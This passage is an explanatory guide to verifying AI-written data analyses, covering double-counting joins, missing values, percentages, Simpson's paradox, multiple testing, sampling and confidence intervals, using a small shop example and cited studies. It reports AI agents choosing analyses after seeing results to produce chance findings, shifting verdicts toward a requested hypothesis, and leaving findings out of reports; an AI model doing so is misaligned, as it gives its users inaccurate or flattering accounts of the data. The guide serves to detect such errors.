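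The models made 6 to 7 errors per 100 words when they received the plays as ordinary text, but only about 2 when they received the same plays in JSON, a format that labels every item, even though the JSON version was more than five times as long. Of the two models, Llama made about twice as many number errors per 100 words as Qwen. Llama included more figures, and it added up players' points despite instructions not to.

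It helps to check names before totals. One summary stated that Trae Young and Bogdanovic combined for 61 points for the Atlanta Hawks. The second player should have been De'Andre Hunter, who combined with Young for 75. A checker who started with the arithmetic would have added Bogdanovic's points to Young's and replaced the 61 with another wrong total.

To check a total, begin by writing down what it should cover. For the South, this is the amount of every order from the region, with each order counted once. Then write a query that does this, before looking at the model's own query:

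```sql
SELECT region, COUNT(*), COUNT(amount), SUM(amount)
FROM orders
GROUP BY region
```

For each region, this query returns the number of orders, the number of orders with an amount, and the sum of the amounts. The North has three orders, three amounts and a total of 600. The South has five orders, four amounts and a total of 1,400. Including both counts takes no extra work, and comparing them shows that one order in the South has no amount. Someone who does not write SQL can get the same figures by filtering a spreadsheet.

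Writing the query first helps because people tend to lean towards an answer they have already seen. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before seeing an AI's estimates. The experts gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it matched the error in their own. So a first attempt does not fully protect a checker, but it does leave a written figure that the model did not influence.

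*VADE* describes a stricter version. A second worker receives the question, the evidence and a description of each result, but not its value, and derives everything again. A third worker compares the two analyses and checks the assumptions they share, because "agreement is not proof". Two analyses can contain the same mistake, as an AI system and the answer key did in Jin and Zhu's audit. A query proposed by a tool carries a similar risk if the tool uses the same model that wrote the report.

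The last step is to compare the result with a control total, a figure from a source that did not depend on the query, such as the shop's accounts. If the accounts show sales of 2,000, the model's 2,800 cannot be right unless the accounts use different rules. They may, for instance, deduct refunds or cover a slightly different period, so the checker should check this first. If the accounts showed 2,250, the extra 250 might be the missing amount of order 8, and the checker could ask the shop about it.

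The figures in a report can add up and still be wrong. The model's figure of 2,000 for the South leaves 800 for the North out of a total of 2,800. A report that printed all three numbers would be consistent, even though all three are wrong.

### Double counting through joins

The wrong totals come from joining the orders to the parcels, which counts orders 3 and 6 twice. This changes some figures much more than others.

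| | Orders only | After joining to parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 8 | 10 |
| North | 600 | 800 |
| South | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| South's share | 70% | 71% |
| Rise from Q1 to Q2 | 86% | 200% |
| Smallest, middle and largest amount | 100, 200, 600 | 100, 200, 600 |

The join inflates the North by a third and the South by 43%, so the total is 40% too high but the South's share barely moves. A plausibility check is good at catching a figure that is ten times too large, but poor at catching an error that changes all the figures by a similar proportion.

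Database designers call this a fan trap. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) explains it in terms of grain, the level of detail that one row represents. The order table has one row per order, but the joined table has one row per parcel, so a sum over the joined table counts each order's amount once for every parcel. The paper also gives an example in which the join inflates totals from both tables. One table has revenue by customer, sales channel and date, and the other has units sold by customer, product and date. If a customer used two channels and bought three products on the same day, joining the tables on customer and date gives six rows, and summing them triples the revenue and doubles the units.

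The trap is easy to miss in testing. If every customer in a small sample used one channel and bought one product, the join creates no extra rows and the totals are right, but the same query gives wrong totals on the full data. Karayannidis adds that comparing the total with a source system may reveal the error months later, but not which of many joins caused it.

Newer models still make this mistake. Pillai gave Claude Opus 4.8 the layout of an invented car dealership's database and 100 questions. On 15% of the questions, it counted each line of a repair order as a separate order. This error disappeared when the model also received approved definitions of the business's measures, which specified how to count orders. The questions and data were synthetic, and some questions were designed to provoke such mistakes, so 15% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the improvement suggests that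 many of these errors come from missing definitions, which a company can supply.

Counting rows before and after a join is the simplest way to catch the problem. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a join of scientific data files that made a table 260 times longer without an error message. A monitor that flagged any table growing more than fivefold caught it. That threshold would miss the shop's problem, where the join adds only two rows to eight. If the result should still have one row per order, the checker should expect exactly eight rows and investigate any other number.

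The fix is to remove the join if the total does not need it, as here. If a report needs both sales and parcels, the query should first count the parcels for each order and then join that count to the orders, which keeps one row per order. Adding up only distinct amounts gives the wrong total, 1,600, because orders 3, 5 and 7 are all for 200 and the database keeps only one of them. Counting distinct order numbers correctly returns eight orders. People who write queries also forget to count only distinct values. In a set of 12 faulty reference queries that Jin and Zhu examined, five were missing DISTINCT in a count, and *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports correcting the same fault in reference queries.

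Joins can also lose records. *AskWise* (2026) gives an example with 16 students, two of whom have no recorded friends. A left join, which keeps every row of the first table, counted friends for all 16 students. An inner join counted them only for the 14 with recorded friends. Neither join is wrong in itself, but the average number of friends per student depends on which one is used. The shop would have the same problem if a ninth order had not been sent yet, because an inner join to the parcels would drop that order from sales.

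Disagreements of this kind are common. In the same study, an AI labelled the differences in 100 queries that ran but did not match the reference answers. The source or join differed in 28 queries and the aggregation differed in 27, with some queries in both groups.

### Finding the query behind a wrong figure

Once a checker knows that a total is wrong, it helps to find out why, because the same mistake may affect other figures. If the model's query is available, the checker can now read it. If not, the checker can often reproduce the wrong figure by changing one thing at a time in the correct query. The usual causes are a missing filter, a shifted period, an extra join or a missing value treated as zero.

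The size of the gap is a good clue to the cause. The model's total is 800 too high, which is the sum of orders 3 and 6, the two orders with an extra parcel. Adding the join to the correct query reproduces the model's total of 2,800.

One matching figure can be a coincidence, though. The model's 2,000 for the South is also the true total for the whole shop, so perhaps the model did not filter by region but still labelled the result "South". That would explain the 2,000 but not the 2,800. The join explains both, so it is much more likely. Such coincidences are common with small tables and round numbers. For example, 86% is both the rise from Q1 to Q2 and the South's share of Q1 sales (600 of 700).

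If the model had calculated the rise from the joined table, it would have reported 200%, so it must have used another query for that figure, probably on the orders alone. Two sentences in the same paragraph can thus come from different versions of the data, and a correct figure in one is little evidence that the other is correct.

Rerunning the model's code confirms that the figure in the report came from that code and wasn't mistyped. It can't replace these checks, because it doesn't show whether the code answered the right question; the join, for example, will produce 2,800 every time. The instructions for an AI validator in *DataPraxis* (2026), a project that creates data analysis tasks, include rerunning each script but warn that this "does not itself establish correctness".

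Rankings need a similar test, because a query can return a believable top result even when it sorts the values wrongly. In the question about the French Grand Prix, the database stored lap times as text. Text sorts character by character, so a lap of 11 minutes comes before one of 2 minutes, and a query for the slowest lap would miss it. The existing data contained no such lap, so Jin and Zhu added one to expose the fault. A checker can look at the whole sorted list, not just the first row, which also reveals ties.

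### Missing amounts

The claim that sales rose 86% passes under the rule that totals leave out orders with no amount. But the same rule requires a mention of order 8, which the summary leaves out. The omission matters because the table is so small. Sales rose 100% if order 8 was worth as little as the smallest recorded order, and 171% if it was worth as much as the largest. Counting only customers with complete amounts, which leaves Evans out of both quarters, gives a rise of 160%. It would be better to say that recorded sales rose 86% and that one Q2 order has no amount. None of these figures shows whether the campaign caused the rise.

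*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) allows a missing value to be filled in only when other visible data determine one exact value. If the order table had price and quantity columns, multiplying the two would give the amount of order 8. It has neither, and filling in 200 from Evans's earlier order would be a guess.

Counting a missing amount as zero can change an average without changing the total, so the two need separate checks. The South's average order is 350 if the total of 1,400 is divided by the four orders with recorded amounts, but 280 if it is divided by all five. SQL's averaging function skips missing values and returns 350. A model that first fills the gaps with zeros, a common way to clean data, will get 280. Filling the gap with zero could also lead to the claim that Evans spent nothing in Q2, which the records do not support.

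To test this, *TrustDABench* (2026) deleted one supplier's transaction amount from a table of 21 suppliers but kept the number of transactions. The model's working showed 21 valid counts and 20 valid amounts. Its answer gave an average count over 21 suppliers and an average amount over 20, with no note of the difference. The benchmark treats this as a failure because an exact average for all 21 can't be calculated without the missing amount. An average over 20 suppliers can still be useful, but the reader has to know that one amount is missing, especially if it might be the largest.

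### Averages of averages, and percentages

Averaging regional averages can also give the wrong overall average. The North's average order is 200 and the South's is 350, so the average of the two is 275. But the average of all seven recorded amounts is 2,000 divided by 7, or about 286. Averaging the two regional figures gives the North's three orders as much weight as the South's four. Weighting each regional average by its number of recorded orders gives the correct 286.

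The gap here is small, but it grows when groups differ more in size. If a shop had one order of 1,000 in one region and 99 orders of 100 each in another, the average of the regional averages would be 550, while the average order would be 109. Someone comparing typical regions might want 550, but a sentence about "the average order" should use 109.

A percentage is ambiguous when the text does not state the denominator, the number that the percentage is a share of. Costa's 600 is 30% of all recorded sales and 43% of the South's. Six orders were for 200 or more, which is 75% of all eight orders but 86% of the seven with an amount. A checker can write the percentage as a fraction and say what each number represents. If the text allows two denominators, the sentence needs rewriting even if one of them gives the printed figure.

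Percentage changes need the same care. Q2 sales were 86% higher than Q1 sales, but Q1 sales were only 46% lower than Q2 sales, because the second percentage uses Q2's 1,300 as its base instead of Q1's 700. The South's share of sales fell from 86% in Q1 to 62% in Q2, a fall of 24 percentage points, or 28% of the original share. Calling this "a 24% fall" would be wrong, because the difference of 24 is in percentage points.

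Filters also change denominators, often less visibly. In Pillai's test, "service revenue" was supposed to include only closed orders from retail customers at active dealers. Given only the layout of the database, Claude Opus 4.8 left out required filters on 78% of the questions. The model had no way to know all of the company's rules, so this figure mostly reflects missing information. If a checker recalculates a total with the same filters missing, the two totals will agree even though both include the wrong orders. This is another reason to write down what a total covers before calculating it.

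### What practitioners do

Most people who check AI-written analyses seem to use quicker methods. In September and October 2025, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 18 people in eight countries who make data visualizations, for *Vibe Analysis* (2026). Distrust of the models was widespread, and one person's rule was "never trust LLM output", but the checks the interviewees described were mostly informal.

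| Check | People who mentioned it, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot checks of a few data points | 5 |
| Descriptive statistics, such as the smallest and largest value | 5 |
| Running the model's code | 4 |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another model to check | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |
| Comparing with trusted outside sources | 2 |

These counts come from open conversations averaging 28 minutes, so people may use checks they did not think to mention. The list does not include independent recalculation, though some of the comparisons with raw data may have involved it.

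The shop's double-counted total would survive most of these checks. The figure of 2,800 looks plausible, and a spot check would show that each amount in the joined table matches its order. One interviewee compares "the min, the max, the middle" with the source data, but all three are the same before and after the join. Running the code again returns 2,800 again. Comparing the row counts or the totals before and after the join would expose the error in seconds. The informal checks are better at catching some other errors. For example, a spot check that happened to include Costa would catch the wrong relation, which no total would reveal.

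One of the 18 interviewees described code that runs but groups the data incorrectly, with results that "look very fine at first glance". Some interviewees do not write code and work in programs such as Excel or Tableau, so they could not find such an error by reading the model's script. They could still recalculate the total by filtering the records and summing them.

Specialists often go back to the source in a tool they already know. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use an AI agent to analyse their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, and four opened the data in a separate image viewer, partly because the agent gave them static pictures and they wanted to explore. Hugie and colleagues also cite a study of 22 analysts by Gu and colleagues, in which those comfortable with code read it, while others relied on written explanations or returned to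 the original data.

The equivalent for a sales report is to open the full order table instead of relying on the rows the AI displayed. An excerpt containing only Demir's order would show that Demir spent 600, but not whether anyone else spent more.

Thorough checking takes time, and in the basketball study annotators needed 30 to 60 minutes for each summary of 400 to 500 words. One qualified annotator withdrew because of the time required. Much of the work was searching hundreds of plays by eye. A checker with a database can reuse one correct query for every regional total in a report, but must still look up each name and each single value separately.

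## Checking trends, causes and omissions

Checkers can't tell from querying the eight orders whether the spring campaign drove the growth, or whether the summary left out something important. They have to use judgment, but they can ask these questions in a fixed order and write down their answers so that a colleague can see exactly where they disagree.

Published tests are less helpful here than they are for totals. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of systems that find insights in tables, reports that both the systems and their tests mainly deal with descriptive insights, which summarise the records. Causal insights also depend on assumptions about how the data arose. The survey recommends stating those assumptions, checking them against the data where possible and leaving the rest for the user to judge.

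### Testing "the spring campaign drove the growth"

A checker can first see whether the records contain the variables needed to support the claim. This claim requires at least the dates of the campaign, the customers it reached and what other customers bought in the same period. The order table has none of these, so the claim is unsupported and the check could stop there. But a manager may well then supply the missing records.

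Suppose the campaign ran only in the North, during Q2. Recorded sales there rose from 100 to 500, while sales in the South rose from 600 to 800. This looks like good evidence that the campaign raised sales.

Before accepting a pattern, the checker should see whether it holds under a different grouping or period. Sales rose in both regions, but the overall increase depends on one order. Without Demir's 600, Q2 sales are 700, the same as in Q1, and Demir is in the South, where there was no campaign. Only Adler and Costa have recorded amounts in both quarters, and together they spent 500 in each. The table also covers only two quarters, so it can't show whether sales rise every spring.

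Larger datasets allow many more reasonable analyses, and the conclusion can depend on which one the model uses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in about 5,000 runs. For a hypothesis about television news and political views, the estimated effect ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that an AI auditor had accepted as sound. The analysts had chosen different control variables, statistical methods and ways of combining election years. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which 73 teams of human analysts tested one hypothesis about social policy on the same data and also disagreed on the direction of the effect.

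The checker should also know what the model was asked, because a leading request such as "show how the campaign drove growth" can affect the result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when prompts pushed the AI analysts to search for supporting results than when prompts called the hypothesis implausible.

The checker should then ask what else would explain the pattern. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) includes common problems of this kind in six business scenarios. The same problems could affect the shop.

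| Other explanation | Example | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Something else changed | A competitor closed in April | Sales before and after the closure |
| Season | Sales rise every spring | The same quarters in earlier years |
| The cause ran the other way | The shop paid for a campaign because orders were already rising | Weekly orders before the decision |
| The groups differed from the start | The campaign went to customers who were about to buy | How the shop chose the recipients |
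| The measurement changed | The shop began recording phone orders in Q2 | The date of the change |

The last check is whether the wording is stronger than the evidence. Okumura scores this from 0 to 3. "The spring campaign drove the growth" scores 0 because it treats a coincidence in time as a cause. Adding "please interpret with care" raises it only to 1. A version that names a specific alternative cause, such as Demir's order, scores 2. A score of 3 requires stating which comparison is missing, such as sales to similar customers the campaign did not reach.

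Okumura gave the six scenarios to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. When the prompt asked for an academic examination of the data, 92% to 100% of the answers scored at least 2, depending on the model. When it asked for advice to present at a management meeting, only 7% to 18% did. A follow-up asking the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised 71% to 100% of the low-scoring answers to at least 2. An AI judge scored the answers, but it agreed with Okumura's own blind scores on 90% of a sample of 50.

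Insights written for managers therefore need this check most, and a one-line follow-up is a quick way to get a list of alternatives. But if the model becomes more cautious after the follow-up, that is not evidence against the claim. A causal claim was unjustified in all six scenarios, so the study can't show whether the models would also become more cautious about a justified one.

Cautious wording does not fix an unsupported claim. "This may reflect stress" is unsupported if nothing in the data concerns stress. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' phone and sensor data. An AI judge answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, such as whether it named an unsupported cause or inferred a psychological state. The models usually described the unusual day correctly but then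 added a cause, such as stress, that the data did not show. Telling the models to stay within the evidence reduced the problem by about 40%. Supplying more data did not reliably help, perhaps because it gave the models more material for a plausible story.

Two of the researchers also reviewed 100 of the explanations. They agreed on whether there was any overreach in only 75% of them, and agreed on 86% of the individual questions. Colleagues can see what they disagree about when they record answers to specific questions instead of a single verdict of "unsupported".

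The wording can also fail to match the model's own numbers. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI agents were told to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. One agent's verdicts shifted towards the hypothesis although its estimates barely changed. A checker can guard against this by reading the estimate and writing a sentence about it before reading the model's.

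### When the groups contradict the total

Grouping the records can do more than weaken a pattern. Suppose a model reads two support teams' records and writes that Team B is better at resolving cases.

| | Easy cases resolved | Hard cases resolved | All cases resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 335 of 500 (67%) |
| Team B | 360 of 400 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |

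The totals are right, and Team B leads by 15 percentage points. But Team A resolved a larger share of both the easy cases and the hard ones. B's overall rate is higher because 80% of its cases were easy, while 80% of A's were hard. If each team had an equal number of easy and hard cases and kept the same success rates, A would resolve 77.5% and B 70%. It is therefore correct to say that Team B resolved a larger share of its cases, but the totals don't support the claim that Team B is better.

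This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that it involves no logical contradiction and is related to the problem of averaging averages, since both come from ignoring group sizes.

Milder versions of the paradox are just as misleading. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes one in which a difference appears in the total but not within the groups. If both teams resolved 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, with the same caseloads as before, B would still lead overall by 82% to 58%.

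The checker can quickly compare the mix of cases. If easy cases make up the same share of both teams' work, a team that does better on both easy and hard cases must also do better overall. If the shares differ, the checker should recalculate each team's rates separately for easy and hard cases.

Choosing the groups is harder, because a table with many columns can be split in many ways. Difficulty is a sensible choice if someone recorded it before the team started work. If staff label a case "hard" only after failing to solve it quickly, the label partly measures the team's performance, and comparing teams within each label could mislead. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) also distinguishes reversals in which the trend is the same in every group, as here, from those in which it differs between groups. If A did better on easy cases and B on hard ones, the insight should report both results instead of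 naming a winner.

The grouped rates do not prove that A is better either. A's hard cases may have been easier than B's, and the table has no column that would show this. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests models with a similar problem, in which one university department admits a smaller share of applicants than another overall but a larger share in both the sciences and the humanities. The correct answer is to reject the conclusion, based only on the overall rates, that the first department is less fair.

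### Searching many groups

An AI system can compare hundreds of groups in minutes, and some will look unusual by chance. Analysts usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If there are no real differences and a system runs 20 independent tests at this level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 tests, it is over 99%.

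A descriptive claim, such as that one of 40 clinics had the highest readmission rate in March, is right or wrong regardless of how many comparisons the model made to find it. The number of comparisons matters if the insight implies that this clinic has a lasting problem, because some clinic would have the highest rate even if the clinics differed only by chance.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured how often AI agents report chance findings. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets and GPT-6-Luna in 98%, with two other agents in between. When the researchers ran an agent's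 chosen analyses on new data with no effect, only about 5% of the results were significant. The analyses were sound, but the agents produced false findings by choosing them after seeing the results.

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they ran, which was typically more than 300 by their own count. But the opening of the report included the corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent. A checker should therefore read past the first paragraph and look in the agent's log for the comparisons it tried.

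The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests must meet a threshold of 0.25%. This works only if someone fixes the list of tests before looking at the data. An agent's own list doesn't qualify, because the agent tends to choose tests by what looks promising. In 200 runs on data where researchers had shuffled who received the treatment, one agent's count of its tests ranged from 12 to 1,252.

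Testing findings on fresh data is a better safeguard. *VizRec* (2018), which proposes a system for recommending charts, describes testing each finding on a separate sample as the simplest and safest method. A company can hold back some of its records from the model or wait for the next quarter's data. Holding records back leaves less data for finding real patterns, and waiting doesn't help if the decision is due now.

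Teams can also test the whole system by shuffling a column, such as the quarter of each order, which destroys any real link between quarter and sales. If the system still reports striking trends, there is little reason to trust the trends it reports in the real data. Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment in data from two published studies and added a fake treatment to a third. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the resulting datasets.

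They also propose a correction that reruns the agent on hundreds of smaller samples to measure how much more often it chooses an analysis when the result looks good. This reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%, but it takes extra computing time and misses some real effects. With 240 reruns per analysis, it confirmed a finding in about half of the datasets with a modest real effect, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

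### True statements that the data do not support

Models can also explain a pattern with facts from outside the data. Liu and colleagues measured this in DDR-Bench, a test published in February 2026 that uses the open-ended investigations described earlier. The agents explored three databases covering hospital patients, people with phone and wearable sensors, and US companies that file annual reports. The researchers randomly sampled 1,850 insights from ten models' output and compared each with everything the model had used, including its instructions, queries and query results. They counted an insight as a hallucination if it contained a correct fact that did not follow from this material. They do not say who labelled the insights.

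| Model | Companies | Sensors | Hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.82% | 0% | 0% | 0.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.56% | 0% | 0% | 0.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2.86% | 0.95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93% | 0% | 2.38% | 1.10% |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.33% | 1.61% | 0% | 1.65% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.30% | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.56% | 5.71% | 0% | 3.76% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.98% | 1.11% | 6.15% | 4.08% |
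| MiniMax-M2 | 7.69% | 0% | 9.09% | 5.59% |
| Qwen3-Next | 7.95% | 3.85% | 5.26% | 5.69% |

The paper's text does not match these figures. According to the text, most models have a rate of zero and the others stay below 5%. In the table, no model averages zero and two average more than 5%. Of the 30 results for single databases, 12 are zero and eight are above 5%. The table seems more reliable, because its averages agree with its individual entries. A zero for one model on one database is weak evidence that the true rate is zero, because it is based on only about 60 insights.

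The researchers were looking for memorised facts that might inflate the models' scores, so these rates exclude wrong totals and false statements. A model with a low rate in this table could still get many things wrong.

With company data, models often attributed a financial change to an event that was not in the data, such as an acquisition. A checker who searched the web might find that the acquisition was real and approve the sentence, although that would not show that it caused the change. With hospital data, some queries had a row limit that cut off the patient's list of medications, and the models filled in drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis. Such a list would look plausible to a clinician, but rerunning the query without the limit would show which drugs are in the patient's record.

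### What the insights leave out

To find what a summary omits, a checker needs a list of what it should contain, because checking every sentence covers only what is there. DDR-Bench has such a list, with 2,058 items. For patients and companies, GPT-5 mini extracted facts from clinical notes and the written parts of annual reports. For people with sensors, the items came from surveys and covered, for example, whether a person's depression had improved. The tested models had to work from the structured data alone, and more than fifty experts screened the items to confirm that the data was sufficient. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each tested model's insights supported each item.

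The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, supported an average of 48% of the items on the list and had a hallucination rate of about 4%. A reviewer who checked only for unsupported facts could approve almost everything it wrote without noticing that it had missed about half the items.

Newer models would probably find more, and the 48% is a rough figure. GPT-5 mini sometimes rejected an insight for lacking a specific number, although the models' instructions had discouraged listing figures. On the sensor data, each item had three possible answers (better, worse or about the same), so Claude's 40% is not much better than the third or so that random guessing would get right.

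Claude left some of its findings out of its final reports. The notes it wrote while investigating supported 77% of the company items, but the final reports supported only 61%. Comparing a report with the model's notes is therefore an easy way to look for omissions.

Most omissions arise earlier, while the model is exploring the data. Liu and colleagues examined 206 failures by hand and attributed 58% to insufficient exploration, meaning that the model never opened the right table, stopped too soon, or found the right data but did not analyse them further. Other failures included mistaking a falling trend for a rising one. The stronger models often drew conclusions that went beyond the data.

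Asking a model about specific facts can recover some of those it left out. When the researchers turned each checklist item into a question, Qwen3-Next's score rose from 46% to 71% on the company data and from about 20% to 27% on the hospital data, but fell slightly on the sensor data. The model could therefore have found many of the missing facts, but a reviewer has to know which questions to ask.

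### Writing the checklist first

Reviewers should write their checklist before they read the insights, because a summary draws attention to whatever it mentions. They need the column definitions, some basic figures and a clear idea of what the report is for. It helps to start from the decision the reader has to make. If the shop's manager is deciding whether to repeat the spring campaign, five items might be enough.

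| What the summary should cover | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The change in recorded sales | Correct |
| Sales in each region | Wrong for the South, missing for the North |
| Any missing amounts | Nothing |
| Whether one customer or order explains the change | Nothing |
| Customers who spent less | Nothing |

The fourth item matters most. A manager who reads that sales rose 86% may repeat the campaign, but might not if they also knew that a single order accounted for the whole rise. Two reviewers can write separate lists of what the summary should include, then combine them and mark the essential items before either reads the summary. They should report coverage separately from the claim error rate, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

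Any such list is partly arbitrary, including in its length. InsightEval, Zhu and colleagues' attempt to repair an earlier test, provides ten insights for every dataset, however many things in it are worth reporting. Adding "which region sold more" to the shop's list would raise the summary's coverage from one item in five to two in six, because the South did sell more.

The overlap between checklist items and the weight given to each also affect the score. In DDR-Bench's sample checklist for an electricity company, three of the ten items concern improved profits or margins in 2024, so a model that misses this improvement loses credit three times. In the sample for a hospital patient, the patient's sex counts as much as a diagnosis of metastatic cancer. Marking essential items helps with weighting, and merging items that a single sentence could answer reduces overlap.

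Experts may not agree on what makes an insight good. In *Insights Generator* (2026), 12 experts rated 23 insights for correctness, depth, evidence and practical use. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10. The insights came from logs of AI agents, and experts might agree more about sales reports. The two systems that wrote the insights received nearly the same average ratings, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. But when practitioners used the reports to improve an AI agent, one system's reports led to a gain of 30.4 percentage points and the other's to 16.2. This is a good reason to base a checklist on what readers will do with the report.

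A checklist is more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how much of the important content a report covers. Liu and colleagues tested whether their checklist was unfair to models that found insights it did not cover. They compared the usefulness of insights that had not helped with any checklist item, and the models ranked in much the same order as on the checklist. This is reassuring, but GPT-5 mini also made those comparisons, after helping to write the checklist and score the models against it.

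Sometimes the insights will contain something important that the reviewers did not think of. Reviewers can add it to the checklist for the next report, but adding it to the current checklist would raise the system's score by including an item taken from its own output.

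## How many insights to check, and how to choose them

The basketball annotators needed 30 to 60 minutes for each summary. At that pace, a team whose system writes 1,000 reports a quarter would need at least 500 hours to check them all. Most teams will check a sample instead, and what they can conclude from it depends on its size and how they chose it.

### The sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list from which checkers draw their sample. If the shop has grown and its system now writes 1,000 reports a quarter, with ten claims each, the frame should list all 1,000 reports, including any that a manager rejected or rewrote. If it lists only the reports that went out, the error rate will reflect the manager's screening as well as the system's accuracy.

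The team should also decide whether it wants to know about those 1,000 reports or about the system in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends making the same choice explicit for AI tests. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Estimates for the wider range are less certain, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Similarly, a team that checks every report from one quarter knows that quarter's error rate, apart from the checkers' own mistakes, but can only estimate the error rate of future reports.

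A program should choose the sample at random, because people tend to pick what looks interesting or easy. Taking every tenth report is usually fine too. But if the system writes ten regional reports each night in the same order, every tenth report will cover the same region.

If the team randomly draws one claim from each report, claims in longer reports are less likely to be checked. A claim has a 1 in 5 chance of selection in a five-claim report but a 1 in 20 chance in a 20-claim report. If long reports have a higher claim error rate, the sample will underestimate the system's overall claim error rate. The team can correct this by weighting each sampled claim by the number of claims in its report.

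### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

A simple random sample gives every claim the same chance of selection. It is easy to analyse but may include very few claims of a rare type. Stratified sampling avoids that by dividing the claims into groups, called strata, and drawing at random from each. Risk-based selection concentrates on claims that seem likely to be wrong or that would do the most damage if they were.

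A team can combine the last two. Suppose the shop's team considers 1,000 of its 10,000 claims risky because they state a cause or depend on a join. The team draws 100 claims at random from the risky group and 100 from the rest.

| Group | All claims | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |

The checkers found 32 errors in 200 claims, or 16%, but this is far too high for the system as a whole because half the sample came from a group with a tenth of the claims. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of all claims:

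overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … 

Here W is a group's share of the frame and p is the error rate in its sample. The result is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. Equivalently, each risky claim in the sample stands for 10 claims and each of the others stands for 90, so the 30 and 2 errors stand for 300 and 180, or 480 in 10,000.

If the team had checked only risky claims, weighting could not have corrected the estimate. A 30% error rate in that group is compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 3%, if all the other claims are right, to 93%, if they are all wrong. Weighting also fails when a reviewer picks claims on a hunch, because nobody knows how likely each claim was to be picked. The team can still use the reviewer's instincts if the reviewer flags suspicious claims across the whole frame and the team treats those claims as one group and draws a random sample from the rest.

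Checking more of the risky claims finds more errors to fix, but it improves the estimate of the overall error rate less than checking more of the others. One more error found among the risky claims would raise the estimated overall rate by 0.1 percentage points, while one more among the others would raise it by 0.9. If the two error rates in the table are about right, checking 53 risky claims and 147 others would estimate the overall rate slightly more precisely than checking 100 of each.

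### Confidence intervals

Suppose the team draws 100 claims at random and 5 are wrong. The best estimate of the claim error rate is 5%, but another 100 claims might have contained 3 errors or 9. A 95% confidence interval gives a range that accounts for this variation. If the team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would include the true rate.

The usual textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of claims. For 5 errors in 100, the interval is 0.7% to 9.3%. For no errors in 100, it is 0% to 0%, which would mean the system never makes a mistake.

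This interval can also fail with large samples. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%. The interval includes that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all samples. For these samples, the interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 observations and just below it with 592, so the interval no longer includes the true rate.

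Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, proposed a better method. The textbook formula calculates uncertainty as though the observed rate were the true one. Wilson's method tests each possible true rate and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the observed result. For example, if the true rate were 11.2%, the rates in samples of 100 would typically vary by about 3.15 percentage points (the standard error). An observed rate of 5% would then be about 1.96 standard errors below the true rate, which is the cutoff for 95% confidence, so 11.2% is the upper limit.

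With x wrong claims and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√n/(n + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

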